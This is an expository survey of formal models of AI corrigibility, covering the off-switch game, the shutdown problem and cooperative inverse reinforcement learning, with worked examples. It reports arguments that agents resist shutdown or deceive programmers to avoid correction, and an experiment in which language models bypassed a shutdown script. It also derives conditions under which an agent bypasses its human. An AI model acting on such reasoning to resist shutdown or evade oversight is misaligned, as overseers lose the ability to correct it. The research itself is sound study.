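# Formal models of corrigibility and cooperative inference with one or several AI agents

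## What it means for an agent to defer, and the game theory needed

In AI safety research, a corrigible agent is an AI system that accepts correction from the people it works for, including a decision to switch it off. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have studied this property with small game-theoretic models of an agent (the AI system, which older papers call the robot) and a principal (a human the agent acts for, who may correct it). The agent usually has three choices: act without the human, wait and let the human decide, or switch itself off. Researchers work out which choice has the highest value for the agent, and how the answer changes with what the agent knows and how well the human decides. Related models cover cooperative inference, in which the agent does not initially know what the human wants and learns it from what the human does.

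### Why an agent would resist its off switch

In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing suggested that people might keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments" (quoted in *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2008) later argued that a capable machine would have a reason to prevent this. His example is a robot built only to play chess, which he says will resist attempts to turn it off unless its designers take special precautions.

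Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, explains why a game-playing robot would resist being unplugged. The robot's utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, rewards winning games. An unplugged robot wins no games, so a future in which it is unplugged scores very low. Any action that makes unplugging less likely raises the robot's expected score, and a robot that always picks the highest-scoring action will pick that one, even if it has no instinct for survival.

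*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) extends the point to almost any fixed utility function U, since an agent can usually attain more of U if it keeps running. The paper applies the same reasoning to repairs. If the agent learns that the programmers meant to install a different function U\*, it still rates a switch to U\* poorly, because it judges the switch only by U. Learning of the mistake therefore gives it no reason to accept the correction, and may give it a reason to deceive the programmers.

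Thorstad (2026) shows in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the argument needs more premises than are usually stated. An agent may have many goals at once, and survival may help with one of them without helping with the whole set, because the set can include respect for what people prefer. Omohundro allows for something like this when he describes AI drives as tendencies that operate "unless something explicitly contradicts them".

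Evidence from trained systems is mixed. Thorstad reviews an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that calling the next problem would run a shutdown script. The three most capable models tested, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, bypassed the script and kept answering problems between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), at Google DeepMind, found that resistance disappeared in three leading models once the instructions explained how to shut down. Some of the apparent resistance may therefore have been confusion about which instruction took priority. It is safest to state the theoretical argument as a conditional claim that an agent has a reason to prevent shutdown if its objective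 is fixed and nothing in that objective favours accepting shutdown.

### The 2015 definition and the narrower one

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction. They set at least four requirements:

1. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
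3. It tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button when they break, or at least reports the breakage.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems. Any new agent it creates must be corrigible too.

To study corrigibility mathematically, Soares and colleagues narrow it to the shutdown problem, which asks for a utility function that meets five conditions. The agent must (1) shut down when someone presses its shutdown button, (2) have no incentive to prevent the press, (3) have no incentive to cause it, (4) build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands, and (5) otherwise pursue its ordinary task. Soares and colleagues knew of no function that meets all five, and Nayebi (2026) still uses a paraphrase of the list as his definition of corrigibility.

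Corrigibility needs a condition against causing the press because an agent that gains from shutdown might do harm on purpose so that people reach for the button. The games therefore list switching off as a separate choice, and their definition of corrigibility has two parts. In these games, an agent is corrigible if it weakly prefers to wait, meaning that waiting is worth at least as much to it as acting directly and at least as much as switching off. For example, an agent that values waiting at 4, acting at 3 and switching off at 0 is corrigible, but it would not be if it valued acting at 5.

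This property is much narrower than the one on the 2015 list. An agent can pass the test and still describe its plan misleadingly, fail to repair a broken shutdown button or build a successor that has no button. A proof of corrigibility in one of these games covers part of the first requirement and does not address the other three. The term's meaning also varies outside the games. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) defines corrigibility as following a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing them.

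### Obedience, interruptibility and alignment

Obedience, or doing what one is told, is one of three neighbouring ideas that are easy to confuse with corrigibility. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) measure it as the probability that the robot follows the human's order, and doubt that more obedience is always better. A self-driving car should give up control when its owner takes over because it is going too fast in the snow, but it should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

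Interruptibility concerns how being interrupted affects what an agent learns. A system that learns from reward may learn to avoid situations in which people keep halting it, or to disable the button they use. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong introduced safe interruptibility in 2016 to prevent this. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) restates the idea as a requirement that the behaviour the agent finally learns be worth the same whether or not people interrupted it during training. Some common methods already meet this requirement. Q-learning, for instance, scores an action by its reward plus the value of the best move available afterwards, so the score doesn't change if a human then forces some other move. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016)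 describes interruptibility as an attempt to formalise one piece of corrigibility.

Alignment means having the right objective, which in these models is the principal's. Nayebi presents corrigibility as a more modest target than alignment, because it does not require anyone to write down all of human value.

For any two of the four properties, an agent can have one without the other. The invented cases below all concern a robot that carries medicines around a hospital for a nurse, and they use "corrigibility" in the narrow sense.

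| The robot is | but not | Case |
|---|---|---|
| corrigible | obedient | The nurse tells it to throw out a box that she probably still needs. It keeps the box and asks her. |
| aligned | obedient | The nurse misreads a label and orders the wrong drug. It brings the right one. |
| obedient | interruptible | It halts at every order to halt, but past halts have taught it to use corridors where no nurse will see it. |
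| interruptible | corrigible | Past halts have left no mark on what it learned. It still sets off without asking, even when it has reason to doubt the plan. |
| aligned | corrigible | It knows which drug each patient needs, and does not wait for a nurse so tired that her answers are often wrong. |
| interruptible | aligned | Its reward counts deliveries and ignores whether the drug was correct. Halts do not disturb its learning, so it learns to maximise the wrong quantity. |

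By the 2015 definition, a robot that overrides the tired nurse has failed. In the games, overriding her is correct, because the only standard is how well things turn out for the human, and waiting for a bad decision leads to a worse outcome.

### Utility, belief and equilibrium

An example introduces most of the remaining concepts. Suppose an agent with a drinks trolley brings Ann tea or coffee. The drink she prefers is worth 10 to her, the other is worth −5, and no drink is worth 0. The agent's *belief* is its probability distribution over the facts it does not know. Here, it believes there is a 60% chance that she prefers tea. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities. Tea has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4, and coffee has 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5 = 1, so the agent brings tea.

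Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the standard defence of assuming that an agent reasons this way, which is that any other pattern of choice leaves it open to exploitation. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will pay to travel in circles. Philosophers dispute some of the axioms behind this result, but the models in this literature mostly assume it.

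*Bayesian updating* revises a belief when evidence arrives. Suppose Ann now helps herself to coffee, and that 20% of the time people take the drink they like less. The agent multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of what it saw under that hypothesis. That gives 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for tea and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for coffee. The agent then divides each by their sum, 0.44, so that they add up to one. The chance that she prefers tea is now 0.12 / 0.44, or about 27%, and coffee is the better choice, with an expected utility of about 5.9.

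Many of the models replace the two-way question about tea with the continuous question of how much a proposed action is worth to the human. The agent's belief is then often a Gaussian, or bell curve, whose mean μ is the agent's best guess and whose standard deviation σ measures how unsure it is.

In a *common-payoff game*, all players receive the same utility. For example, two people carrying a piano can use the front door or the back. Each gets 10 if both choose the front, 6 if both choose the back, and 0 if they choose differently. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own strategy. It is an equilibrium for both carriers to choose the front. It is also an equilibrium for both to choose the back, because a carrier who switched to the front alone would reduce the payoff from 6 to 0. Shared interests therefore do not guarantee the best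 outcome. Both equilibria are *pure*, because nobody randomises. There is also a *mixed* equilibrium, in which each carrier picks the front door with probability 3/8 and the expected payoff is only 3.75.

In a *game with private information*, at least one player knows something that the others do not. Game theorists call this hidden fact the player's type, and a strategy specifies a choice for every type the player might have. Ann's type is her taste. Players with a common payoff receive the same realised utility, but they can still expect different amounts beforehand. If Ann prefers tea and took the coffee by mistake, she values a second coffee at −5, while the agent, which thinks there is a 27% chance that she prefers tea, expects 5.9 from bringing one.

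### Learning from a human who makes mistakes

The flat error rate of 20% is crude, because people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The *softmax human*, also called noisily rational, captures this. She chooses each option with a probability proportional to exp(U/β), where U is the option's value to her. With two options whose values differ by d, she picks the better one with probability

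1 / (1 + exp(−d/β)).

At β = 1 she chooses correctly 73% of the time when the options differ by 1, and 99% of the time when they differ by 5. At β = 5 these figures fall to 55% and 73%. Her choices become perfectly rational as β approaches 0 and random as it grows without limit. Milli and colleagues call β the rationality parameter, although a higher value means a less rational human. Ann's drinks differ by 15, so an error rate of 20% corresponds to a β of about 10.8.

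*Inverse reinforcement learning* uses such a model to find the reward function that best explains observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for good behaviour. Milli and colleagues treat the reward as a weighted sum of features of the situation. Only the human knows the weights, and the robot estimates them from her orders. If Ann ordered coffee a second time, the probability of tea would fall from 27% to about 9%.

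The agent's conclusion depends on the assumed β as much as on Ann's behaviour. If the agent assumed she was infallible, it would have ruled out tea after a single coffee, whereas if it assumed she chose at random, it would still be at 60%.

### What an observation is worth

An ideal Bayesian never expects to lose by looking at free, relevant evidence before making a choice. Suppose a grower must decide tonight whether to pick her grapes or leave them another week. Picking now brings 50. Waiting brings 100, or nothing if there is a frost, and she puts the chance of frost at 30%. Waiting has an expected value of 0.7 × 100 = 70, so without further evidence she waits.

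If she first gets a free forecast that is always right, she picks only when frost is coming, and her expectation rises to 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 100 = 85. If the forecast is right 80% of the time, a warning has probability 0.38 and raises the chance of frost to 63%, so she picks after a warning and waits otherwise. The probability of neither a warning nor a frost is 0.56, so her expectation is 0.38 × 50 + 0.56 × 100 = 75. If the forecast is right 60% of the time, a warning raises the chance of frost to only 39%. Waiting is then still worth 61, so she waits whatever the forecast is and expects 70, as before.

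The general statement compares two ways of using an observation o before choosing an action a:

average over o of [max over a of E(U(a) | o)] ≥ max over a of E(U(a)).

The right-hand side is what she gets if she fixes her action in advance and ignores the forecast. She can still take that action after seeing the forecast, so picking the best action for each forecast cannot do worse on average. An observation has positive value only if some possible result would change her choice.

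Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent which cannot learn more about its reward function can replace its uncertainty with the average reward and behave exactly as before. The uncertainty affects its behaviour only when it might still learn more.

Each condition in the principle is necessary. If the 80% forecast costs 6, it is not worth buying, because it adds only 5. The grower must also judge her source correctly. Suppose the forecast is right 60% of the time but she believes it is right 95% of the time. She will pick at every warning and average 0.46 × 50 + 0.42 × 100 = 65, which is less than the 70 she would have had without it. The principle also covers only a single decision-maker. In a game, other players may change their behaviour because they know she has seen the forecast. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues base their case for deference on the same principle, with the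 human's decision to allow or stop an action replacing the forecast.

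## The off-switch game with one agent and one human

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues presented the off-switch game at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2017. It differs from the grower's problem in one respect, because the grower can ignore the forecast, but an agent that has handed the decision to a human cannot go ahead once she has switched it off.

### Moves and payoffs

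The agent is considering an action that is worth U to the human. She knows U but cannot write her preferences down for the agent, which has only a belief about U. The agent moves first and may act, wait or switch itself off. If it acts, it bypasses her, for instance by disabling the off switch. If it waits, it tells her the proposed action, and she either allows it or switches the agent off. Both players receive the payoff shown below.

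| Agent's choice | Human would allow the action | Human would switch the agent off |
|---|---|---|
| act | U | U |
| wait | U | 0 |
| off | 0 | 0 |

Setting "off" at 0 only fixes the scale, so U measures how much better or worse the action is than doing nothing.

Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action worth U. Waiting is then worth E[π(U)U] to the agent, because the action goes ahead only if she allows it. Acting is worth E[U]. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the incentive to wait as the difference between waiting and the better of the other two choices:

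Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0).

The agent is corrigible, in the narrow sense used in these games, when Δ is zero or more.

### A human who always chooses correctly

A rational human allows the action when U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise, so waiting for her decision yields the larger of U and 0. Acting immediately always yields U, and switching off always yields 0. Neither can do better than waiting, whatever the value of U, so Δ cannot be negative.

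The size of Δ comes from two comparisons. Compared with acting, waiting gains the harm that the human prevents. Compared with switching off, it gains the benefit that she lets through. Δ is the smaller of these two gains:

Δ = min( P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0], P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0] ).

Both terms are positive if the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad. The game's main theorem is that, with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better if the agent is unsure of the sign of U.

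The theorem holds even when the agent is almost sure the action is good, but its incentive to wait is then small. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, illustrates this with computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of an assistant considering an expensive hotel for its user. If the assistant thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, booking at once is worth 10 on average and asking first is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. If the range is −10 to 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so the advantage of asking falls from 8 to 0.5.

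An agent that is certain of U gains nothing by waiting for the human. If it knows that U is positive, waiting lowers its expected utility by U × (1 − π(U)) compared with acting, because she may stop a good action. If it knows that U is negative, waiting lowers it by |U| × π(U) compared with switching off, because she may allow a bad one. (The 2017 paper swaps these two cases, but its conclusion is right.) The loss is zero only if she never errs, so an agent that is certain of U is indifferent about waiting for a perfect human and prefers not to wait for an imperfect one.

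Uncertainty about U is not enough by itself either. Suppose the human allows the action with a fixed probability p, regardless of the action's value. Waiting is then worth p × E[U]. This lies between 0, the value of switching off, and E[U], the value of acting, so waiting is never better than both. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a human to lightning, which may also shut a robot down but gives no information about whether the robot was doing harm. An agent that models the human this way is at best indifferent to its off switch. Soares and colleagues had reached a similar result in 2015 by adjusting the agent's utility function.

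### A human who sometimes errs

Most people fall between the perfect human and the lightning. Take an invented case in which U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting for a rational human is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, since she stops every harmful action. If she makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

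Waiting is worth more than 2 only if the human's error rate e is below 0.4. If e is 0.1, waiting is worth 5, so the agent waits. If e is 0.5, the human's decision is no better than a coin toss and waiting is worth 1, so the agent acts.

The limit of 0.4 is also the probability that the agent would be wrong if it acted on its own best guess. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the agent should wait if the human errs less often than the agent would.

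Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model error with the softmax human, who errs less when more is at stake. In the invented case her error rate is 1 / (1 + exp(10/β)), which is below 0.4 as long as β is below about 24.7. They then give the agent a Gaussian belief with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and show that

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C).

Here C is the event that the human overrules the agent's best guess, by stopping an action with a positive μ or allowing one with a negative μ. The first term is what the agent gains because her decision depends on U. It contains π′(U), the slope of π, which is how much more likely she becomes to allow an action as its value rises. The second term is what the agent would lose if she overruled it at random. Both E[π′(U)] and P(C) depend on μ, σ and β, so the formula does not directly show where the agent stops waiting. The 2017 paper plots that boundary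 for a few values of μ.

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, found the boundary exactly. With a Gaussian belief and a softmax human, the agent is corrigible if and only if

|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β).

The rule from the invented case leads to the same threshold. Suppose μ is positive and U is either +x or −x, where x is the size of the stakes. Under the Gaussian belief, the odds that the action is good are exp(2μx/σ²) to 1. The odds that a softmax human chooses correctly are exp(x/β) to 1, so she is the better judge if x/β > 2μx/σ². The threshold is simple because x cancels, leaving μ < σ²/(2β), so the human is the better judge either at every size of stakes or at none.

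Agrawal and colleagues prove the result differently. For a positive μ, they write Δ as an average over the Gaussian and move part of the softmax formula into its density, which shifts the mean from μ to μ − σ²/(2β). The remaining function is antisymmetric, so its average is zero exactly when the shifted mean is zero. For a negative μ, they prove that reversing the sign of every value in the belief leaves Δ unchanged. An agent outside the threshold acts if μ is positive and switches off if μ is negative.

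A few values calculated from the formula show what moves the threshold.

| σ | β | σ²/(2β) | Choice if μ = 3 | Choice if μ = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 8 | wait | wait |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | act | off |
| 8 | 4 | 8 | wait | wait |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | act | off |

Doubling β halves the threshold, and doubling σ quadruples it. A larger σ makes the agent less sure of the sign of U. It also makes high stakes more likely, and a softmax human is more reliable when stakes are high. This second effect depends entirely on the softmax assumption. If the human errs at the same rate whatever the stakes, for example because she is tired, only the ratio of μ to σ matters, and higher stakes give the agent no extra reason to wait.

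Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do (low σ), and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving (high β). They think it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch. Designers could make an agent more deferential by raising σ, but an agent that is less sure than its evidence warrants is also less useful.

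### The seven premises

The argument for waiting depends on seven premises.

1. **The agent maximises the human's utility.** *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes building such an agent as a difficult open problem in itself.
2. **The agent is uncertain about the sign of U.** An agent that has learned all it can, or that started with a badly wrong belief, may have no real doubt left.
3. **The human knows what the action is worth.** If the agent has information that she lacks, her decision may be a poor guide to U.
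4. **The human chooses well enough.** Her errors must cost less than the mistakes she prevents.
5. **Asking is free.** The payoff from waiting includes no charge for her time.
6. **Nothing else supplies the same information.** Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an agent with another source might disable its off switch, consult that source and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) repeats the warning, and concludes that deference depends on where an agent can get its information as well as on how well calibrated it is.
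7. **There is one agent and one human.** Agents that would each wait when alone may not wait when they act together.

The sixth premise matters only if another one fails. If the human is fully informed and makes no mistakes, and waiting for her doesn't reduce the payoff, the agent already gets the larger of U and 0 by waiting, and no other source can improve on that. If she makes mistakes or consulting her reduces the payoff, a source that is more accurate or reduces the payoff less can give the agent a reason to bypass her.

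### How well the human must choose

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, test the fourth premise without assuming Gaussian beliefs or softmax errors, which they consider unrealistic in most cases. They model an erring human as a rational player who, with some probability, wants what is good for her and otherwise wants the opposite. Because she has only two options, choosing the wrong one is the same as pursuing the opposite goal.

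Five numbers then determine the agent's best choice. They are the probability P that the action is good, its average gain G if it is good, its average loss L if it is bad, and the probabilities that the human decides correctly in each case, r₊ for good actions and r₋ for bad ones. Waiting is worth

P × r₊ × G − (1 − P) × (1 − r₋) × L,

and it beats acting if

(1 − P) × r₋ × L > P × (1 − r₊) × G.

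The left-hand side is the expected harm that the human prevents, and the right-hand side is the expected benefit that she blocks.

The rule that whoever errs less often should decide holds only when gains and losses are equal. Suppose an action is good with probability 0.9, gains 10 if it is good and loses 50 if it is bad. The human approves only 70% of good actions but stops 95% of bad ones. She is wrong 27.5% of the time, while an agent that always acted would be wrong only 10% of the time. Yet acting is worth 4 on average and waiting for her decision is worth about 6, because blocking a good action forgoes only 10, while stopping a bad one avoids a loss of 50.

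In the hotel example, the imbalance is reversed. With values between −10 and 90, a good booking gains 45 on average and a bad one loses only 5. If the assistant receives the wrong answer with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε. Neth points out that this is less than the 40 from booking at once if ε exceeds about 1.2%. Such errors are easy to imagine, since the assistant may mishear its user, and people sometimes lie about what they want or deceive themselves. Neth adds that a similar example exists for any error rate above zero, because the assistant can always be made more confident.

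Wängberg and colleagues overstate their result when they present their five numbers as sufficient for any pattern of human error. Their formula multiplies an average success rate by an average gain, which is exact only if the human's reliability does not vary with the size of the gain. Suppose a good action is equally likely to be worth 1 or 19, and the human approves 60% of the actions worth 1 and all of those worth 19. Her average success rate is 80% and the average gain is 10, so the formula gives 8 for good actions, while the true figure is (0.6 × 1 + 19) / 2 = 9.8. A softmax human errs mostly on unimportant choices, so the formula underestimates the value of waiting.

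Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, make two other criticisms. They find it counterintuitive to describe an erring human as minimising her own utility. This does not affect the results, because with two options the description is only a way of counting errors. They also object that the agent in this model learns nothing about the human's preferences before it has to choose.

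They therefore add an earlier stage, in which the human sends the agent a message. In their example, she compares risottos with different amounts of butter and reports which of each pair she prefers. The agent fits a statistical model to these comparisons to estimate each recipe's value and how uncertain that estimate is. It then compares a new recipe with the best one she already knows, and can cook the new one, keep to the old one or ask her. If it asks, her judgement is noisy, so she is most likely to err when the two recipes are almost equally good.

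Their results fall into four cases.

| | Agent certain of her utility | Agent uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Human never errs | waiting ties with the best alternative | waiting is always optimal |
| Human sometimes errs | waiting is never optimal | depends on the size of the uncertainty and of the errors |

Uncertainty is therefore necessary but not sufficient for an agent to wait for a fallible human. The same holds when the human's errors come from being unable to tell apart two options whose values are too close, rather than from random noise.

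Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations, each with a randomly drawn utility function and 30 noisy comparisons. An agent that kept only its single best estimate of the human's utility never deferred, as the researchers had proved. Agents that used any of three approximate measures of uncertainty did defer, and the choice of measure made relatively little difference. A rough estimate of uncertainty is therefore much better than none, and the researchers advise against building such agents on models that return only a point estimate, as a standard neural network does.

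A human may also look less reliable to the agent than she is. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers a person who has to choose between two options she cannot rank. She may pick one today and the other tomorrow. An agent that assumes she has a complete ranking will treat the reversal as an error and will have less reason to defer to her. Developers of language models commonly collect preferences through such forced choices, asking people to pick the better of two answers without letting them say that the two are incomparable. The paper's remedy is to drop the assumption that the person can rank every pair.

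### What asking costs

The fifth premise is easier to test. If asking a question reduces utility by c, the agent should ask only when Δ is at least c. In the case with +10 and −10, waiting for a rational human yields 4 more than acting, so asking is worthwhile if c is at most 4. If the human errs 10% of the time, this limit falls to 3.

A much smaller penalty for waiting is enough to make a confident agent act without the human. For a Gaussian belief with mean 3, the gain from waiting for a rational human is about 1.9 when the standard deviation σ is 8, about 0.5 when σ is 4, and about 0.06 when σ is 2. With a penalty of 0.1, the agents with σ of 8 and 4 would still wait, but the agent with σ of 2 would act without the human.

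In the signalling game, Benavoli and colleagues set a penalty proportional to the length of the human's messages, with an extra penalty when the agent defers. Comparisons between recipes have no absolute scale, so they express the penalty as a fraction of the value of the recipe the human already knows. With any positive penalty, an agent that is certain of her utility never defers, even to a human who never errs, because without the penalty it is indifferent about deferring to such a human. They conclude that a human who values her off switch should not penalise messages to the agent.

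However, if a question takes more of the human's time than her answer is worth, the agent serves her better by not asking. The problem arises when the agent's objective penalizes a question by more than the burden it places on her, because the agent will then decide without asking her in cases where she would rather decide herself.

The game also doesn't distinguish between an agent that goes ahead without asking and one that disables its off switch. Both count as choosing to act, and Benavoli and colleagues interpret any failure to defer as disabling the switch. If asking is burdensome, the agent has a reason not to ask, but it has no reason to tamper with a switch that the human could still use on her own initiative, unless it expects her to use it badly.

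The effect of a cost also depends on when it applies. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), an agent may ask, and the human then either trusts it or oversees it. The cost applies only if the agent asks and she oversees. Suppose that trusting means letting the proposal through, she oversees a quarter of the proposals, and her review improves the outcome by 4 on average. If every question costs 1.5, asking loses 0.5 on average, because 0.25 × 4 − 1.5 = −0.5. If only a review costs 1.5, asking gains 0.25 × (4 − 1.5), or about 0.6, on average, and it would still produce a gain if she reviewed proposals less often.

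### Whether the agent expects to learn from the answer

Neth also questions the principle about free information that the argument for waiting relies on. I. J. Good proved this principle in 1967 for an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. A real agent may not meet these conditions.

Neth doubts that any realistic agent could be certain that it will update correctly. Exact Bayesian updating is NP-hard, which makes it at least as hard as notoriously difficult problems such as finding the shortest route through many cities. For continuous quantities, no general procedure can compute it. An agent is also a physical system that can malfunction, and a sufficiently advanced agent would probably know this. If it gives any probability to updating wrongly, it does better in some situations to refuse free information.

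For example, suppose an agent believes an action has a 99% chance of being worth +10 and a 1% chance of being worth −10. Acting has an expected value of 9.8. Hearing a perfectly reliable answer before choosing would raise that to 9.9. But if the agent thinks there is a 2% chance that it will mistake a yes for a no, or a no for a yes, listening is worth only 9.7, so it acts without listening.

Agents that follow other decision theories may avoid information for different reasons. Some theories give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and an agent that follows one may avoid evidence because it could be misleading. Others allow beliefs without precise probabilities, which can have a similar effect. A referee suggested that designers could avoid building such agents. Neth replies that many people are risk-averse and may want their AI systems to be risk-averse too.

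As Neth acknowledges in a note, this part of the objection applies only if the agent chooses again after hearing the human, as when it is told to stop and must then decide whether to comply. It does not apply to the original 2017 game, where the human's decision takes effect automatically and the agent does not have to update anything. For every possible value of U, waiting for a rational human also yields at least as much utility as acting, so even an agent that cares mainly about the worst case has no reason to bypass her.

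Such an agent may value the human's answer and still ignore it. In the hotel example with a 2% chance of a wrong answer, letting the user decide is worth about 39.7, while booking at once is worth 40. If the assistant may hear her answer and then decide for itself, listening is also worth 40, because it will book the hotel whatever she says.

Neth considers the reply to the point about wrong answers that an agent should not defer when the human is probably mistaken. He accepts this is reasonable if the agent started with a sensible prior about her preferences, but with a strange prior the same reasoning can lead it to ignore a correct refusal. The off-switch game appealed to researchers because it seemed to spare designers from having to specify human preferences exactly, but Neth thinks specifying a suitable prior is presumably just as hard.

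The other reply is that failures to defer might be rare. Neth answers that a single failure could be catastrophic if the action is irreversible, and that misleading signals seem too common to assume that failures are unlikely. His argument counts against any claim that uncertainty guarantees deference. It does not contradict the 2017 theorems, which guarantee deference only when the human is rational.

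## Assistance games: learning the objective from what the human does

In the off-switch game, the human can only allow an action or stop it. An assistance game lets her take a full part in the task, and the agent learns what she wants from what she does. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets out the general model, of which the off-switch game is a small special case.

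"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" aims to correct two faults in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. First, an agent that copied a human's reward function would want coffee for itself, when she needs it to want her to have coffee. Second, the method assumes that she acts as if she were alone while the agent watches. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone else to make it, because the learner never finds out where the spare coffee is or what to do if the pot stays on the heat too long.

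### The definition

The table lists the parts of an assistance game, with an example from *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018). A human and an agent prepare a meal together, and only the human knows whether it should be a sandwich or tomato soup.

| Part | Meaning | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| S | the possible states of the world | how much bread, meat and tomato is ready |
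| Aᴴ | the human's actions | prepare one unit of an ingredient, or nothing |
| Aᴿ | the agent's actions | the same |
| T(s′ \| s, aᴴ, aᴿ) | the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | the units prepared join those already there |
| Θ | the possible values of θ, a fixed parameter that only the human sees | sandwich or soup |
| R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) | the reward, which both players share | 1 for completing the right recipe, otherwise 0 |
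| P₀(s₀, θ) | the prior over the first state and θ, which both players know | how likely each recipe is |
| γ | a discount between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards | how much a delay matters |

The game starts with a state and a θ drawn at random from the prior. At each step, both players see the state, each choose an action, and then see each other's action. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximises the expected sum of discounted rewards.

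The human teaches and the agent learns only because this raises the reward that both receive, which has no separate term for teaching or learning. Economists study a similar relationship between employers and employees. Unlike an employee, the agent here has no wishes of its own, and the only obstacle to its serving the human is that it does not know θ. The definition therefore assumes the first premise of the off-switch argument, that the agent maximises the human's utility.

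### Replacing two planners with one

Planning for two players who know different things is usually very hard, because each has to reason about what the other knows. The general problem for a team with private information is NEXP-complete, and general algorithms take doubly exponential time in the size of the problem.

An assistance game is easier to solve because the human's only private information is θ, which never changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a coordinator that sees only what both players see. At each step, the coordinator gives the agent an action and the human a rule that names an action for every possible θ. In the kitchen, the rule might be to prepare bread for a sandwich and tomatoes for soup. The human applies the rule to the θ she knows, and the coordinator uses her action to update its belief about θ.

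The coordinator is a single decision-maker who cannot see part of the state, so its problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), for which algorithms already exist. Each full state is a pair (s, θ), so there are |S| × |Θ| states. For every pair of policies in the original game, the coordinator has a policy that earns the same reward, so solving the coordinator's problem also solves the game.

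The reduction also shows that the agent does not need to remember the whole history. It has seen the same events as the coordinator, so it can hold the same belief about θ. Histories that end in the same state with the same belief leave the same problem to solve, because the past matters only through what it revealed about θ. At least one optimal pair of policies therefore has the agent choose based only on the state and its belief. The human's choice depends on these and on θ, and she can work out the agent's belief because she saw the same events.

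The coordinator still has many choices. The number of possible rules for the human is |Aᴴ| raised to the power |Θ|. With four actions each and two recipes, there are 4² = 16 rules for the human and 4 actions for the agent, or 64 combinations. With ten recipes, there are more than four million combinations.

Malik and colleagues remove this factor. During planning, the agent knows how it intends to respond to each human action. The human knows θ, so the planner can work out her best action for each θ and ignore every other rule she might follow. It then searches only the agent's own actions, and the kitchen has four of these regardless of the number of recipes. For exact methods, this made the calculation several orders of magnitude faster. The change also lets the planner replace the perfectly rational human with a softmax human, as long as her choices depend on how much each action is worth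 to her.

Both methods find the best the two players could do if they agreed on their policies before the human learned θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that nobody can program a real person to follow such an agreement.

### Why the best teacher does not simply do the task well

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a two-step game to show how teaching arises. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the agent initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The human first makes two items, in any combination, while the agent watches. The agent then acts alone, making 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

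The agent will learn nothing more before it acts, so only the average of θ under its belief matters. If that average is m, then 90 paperclips are worth 90m, 90 staples are worth 90(1 − m), and 50 of each are always worth 50. Making 50 of each is best when m is between 4/9 and 5/9.

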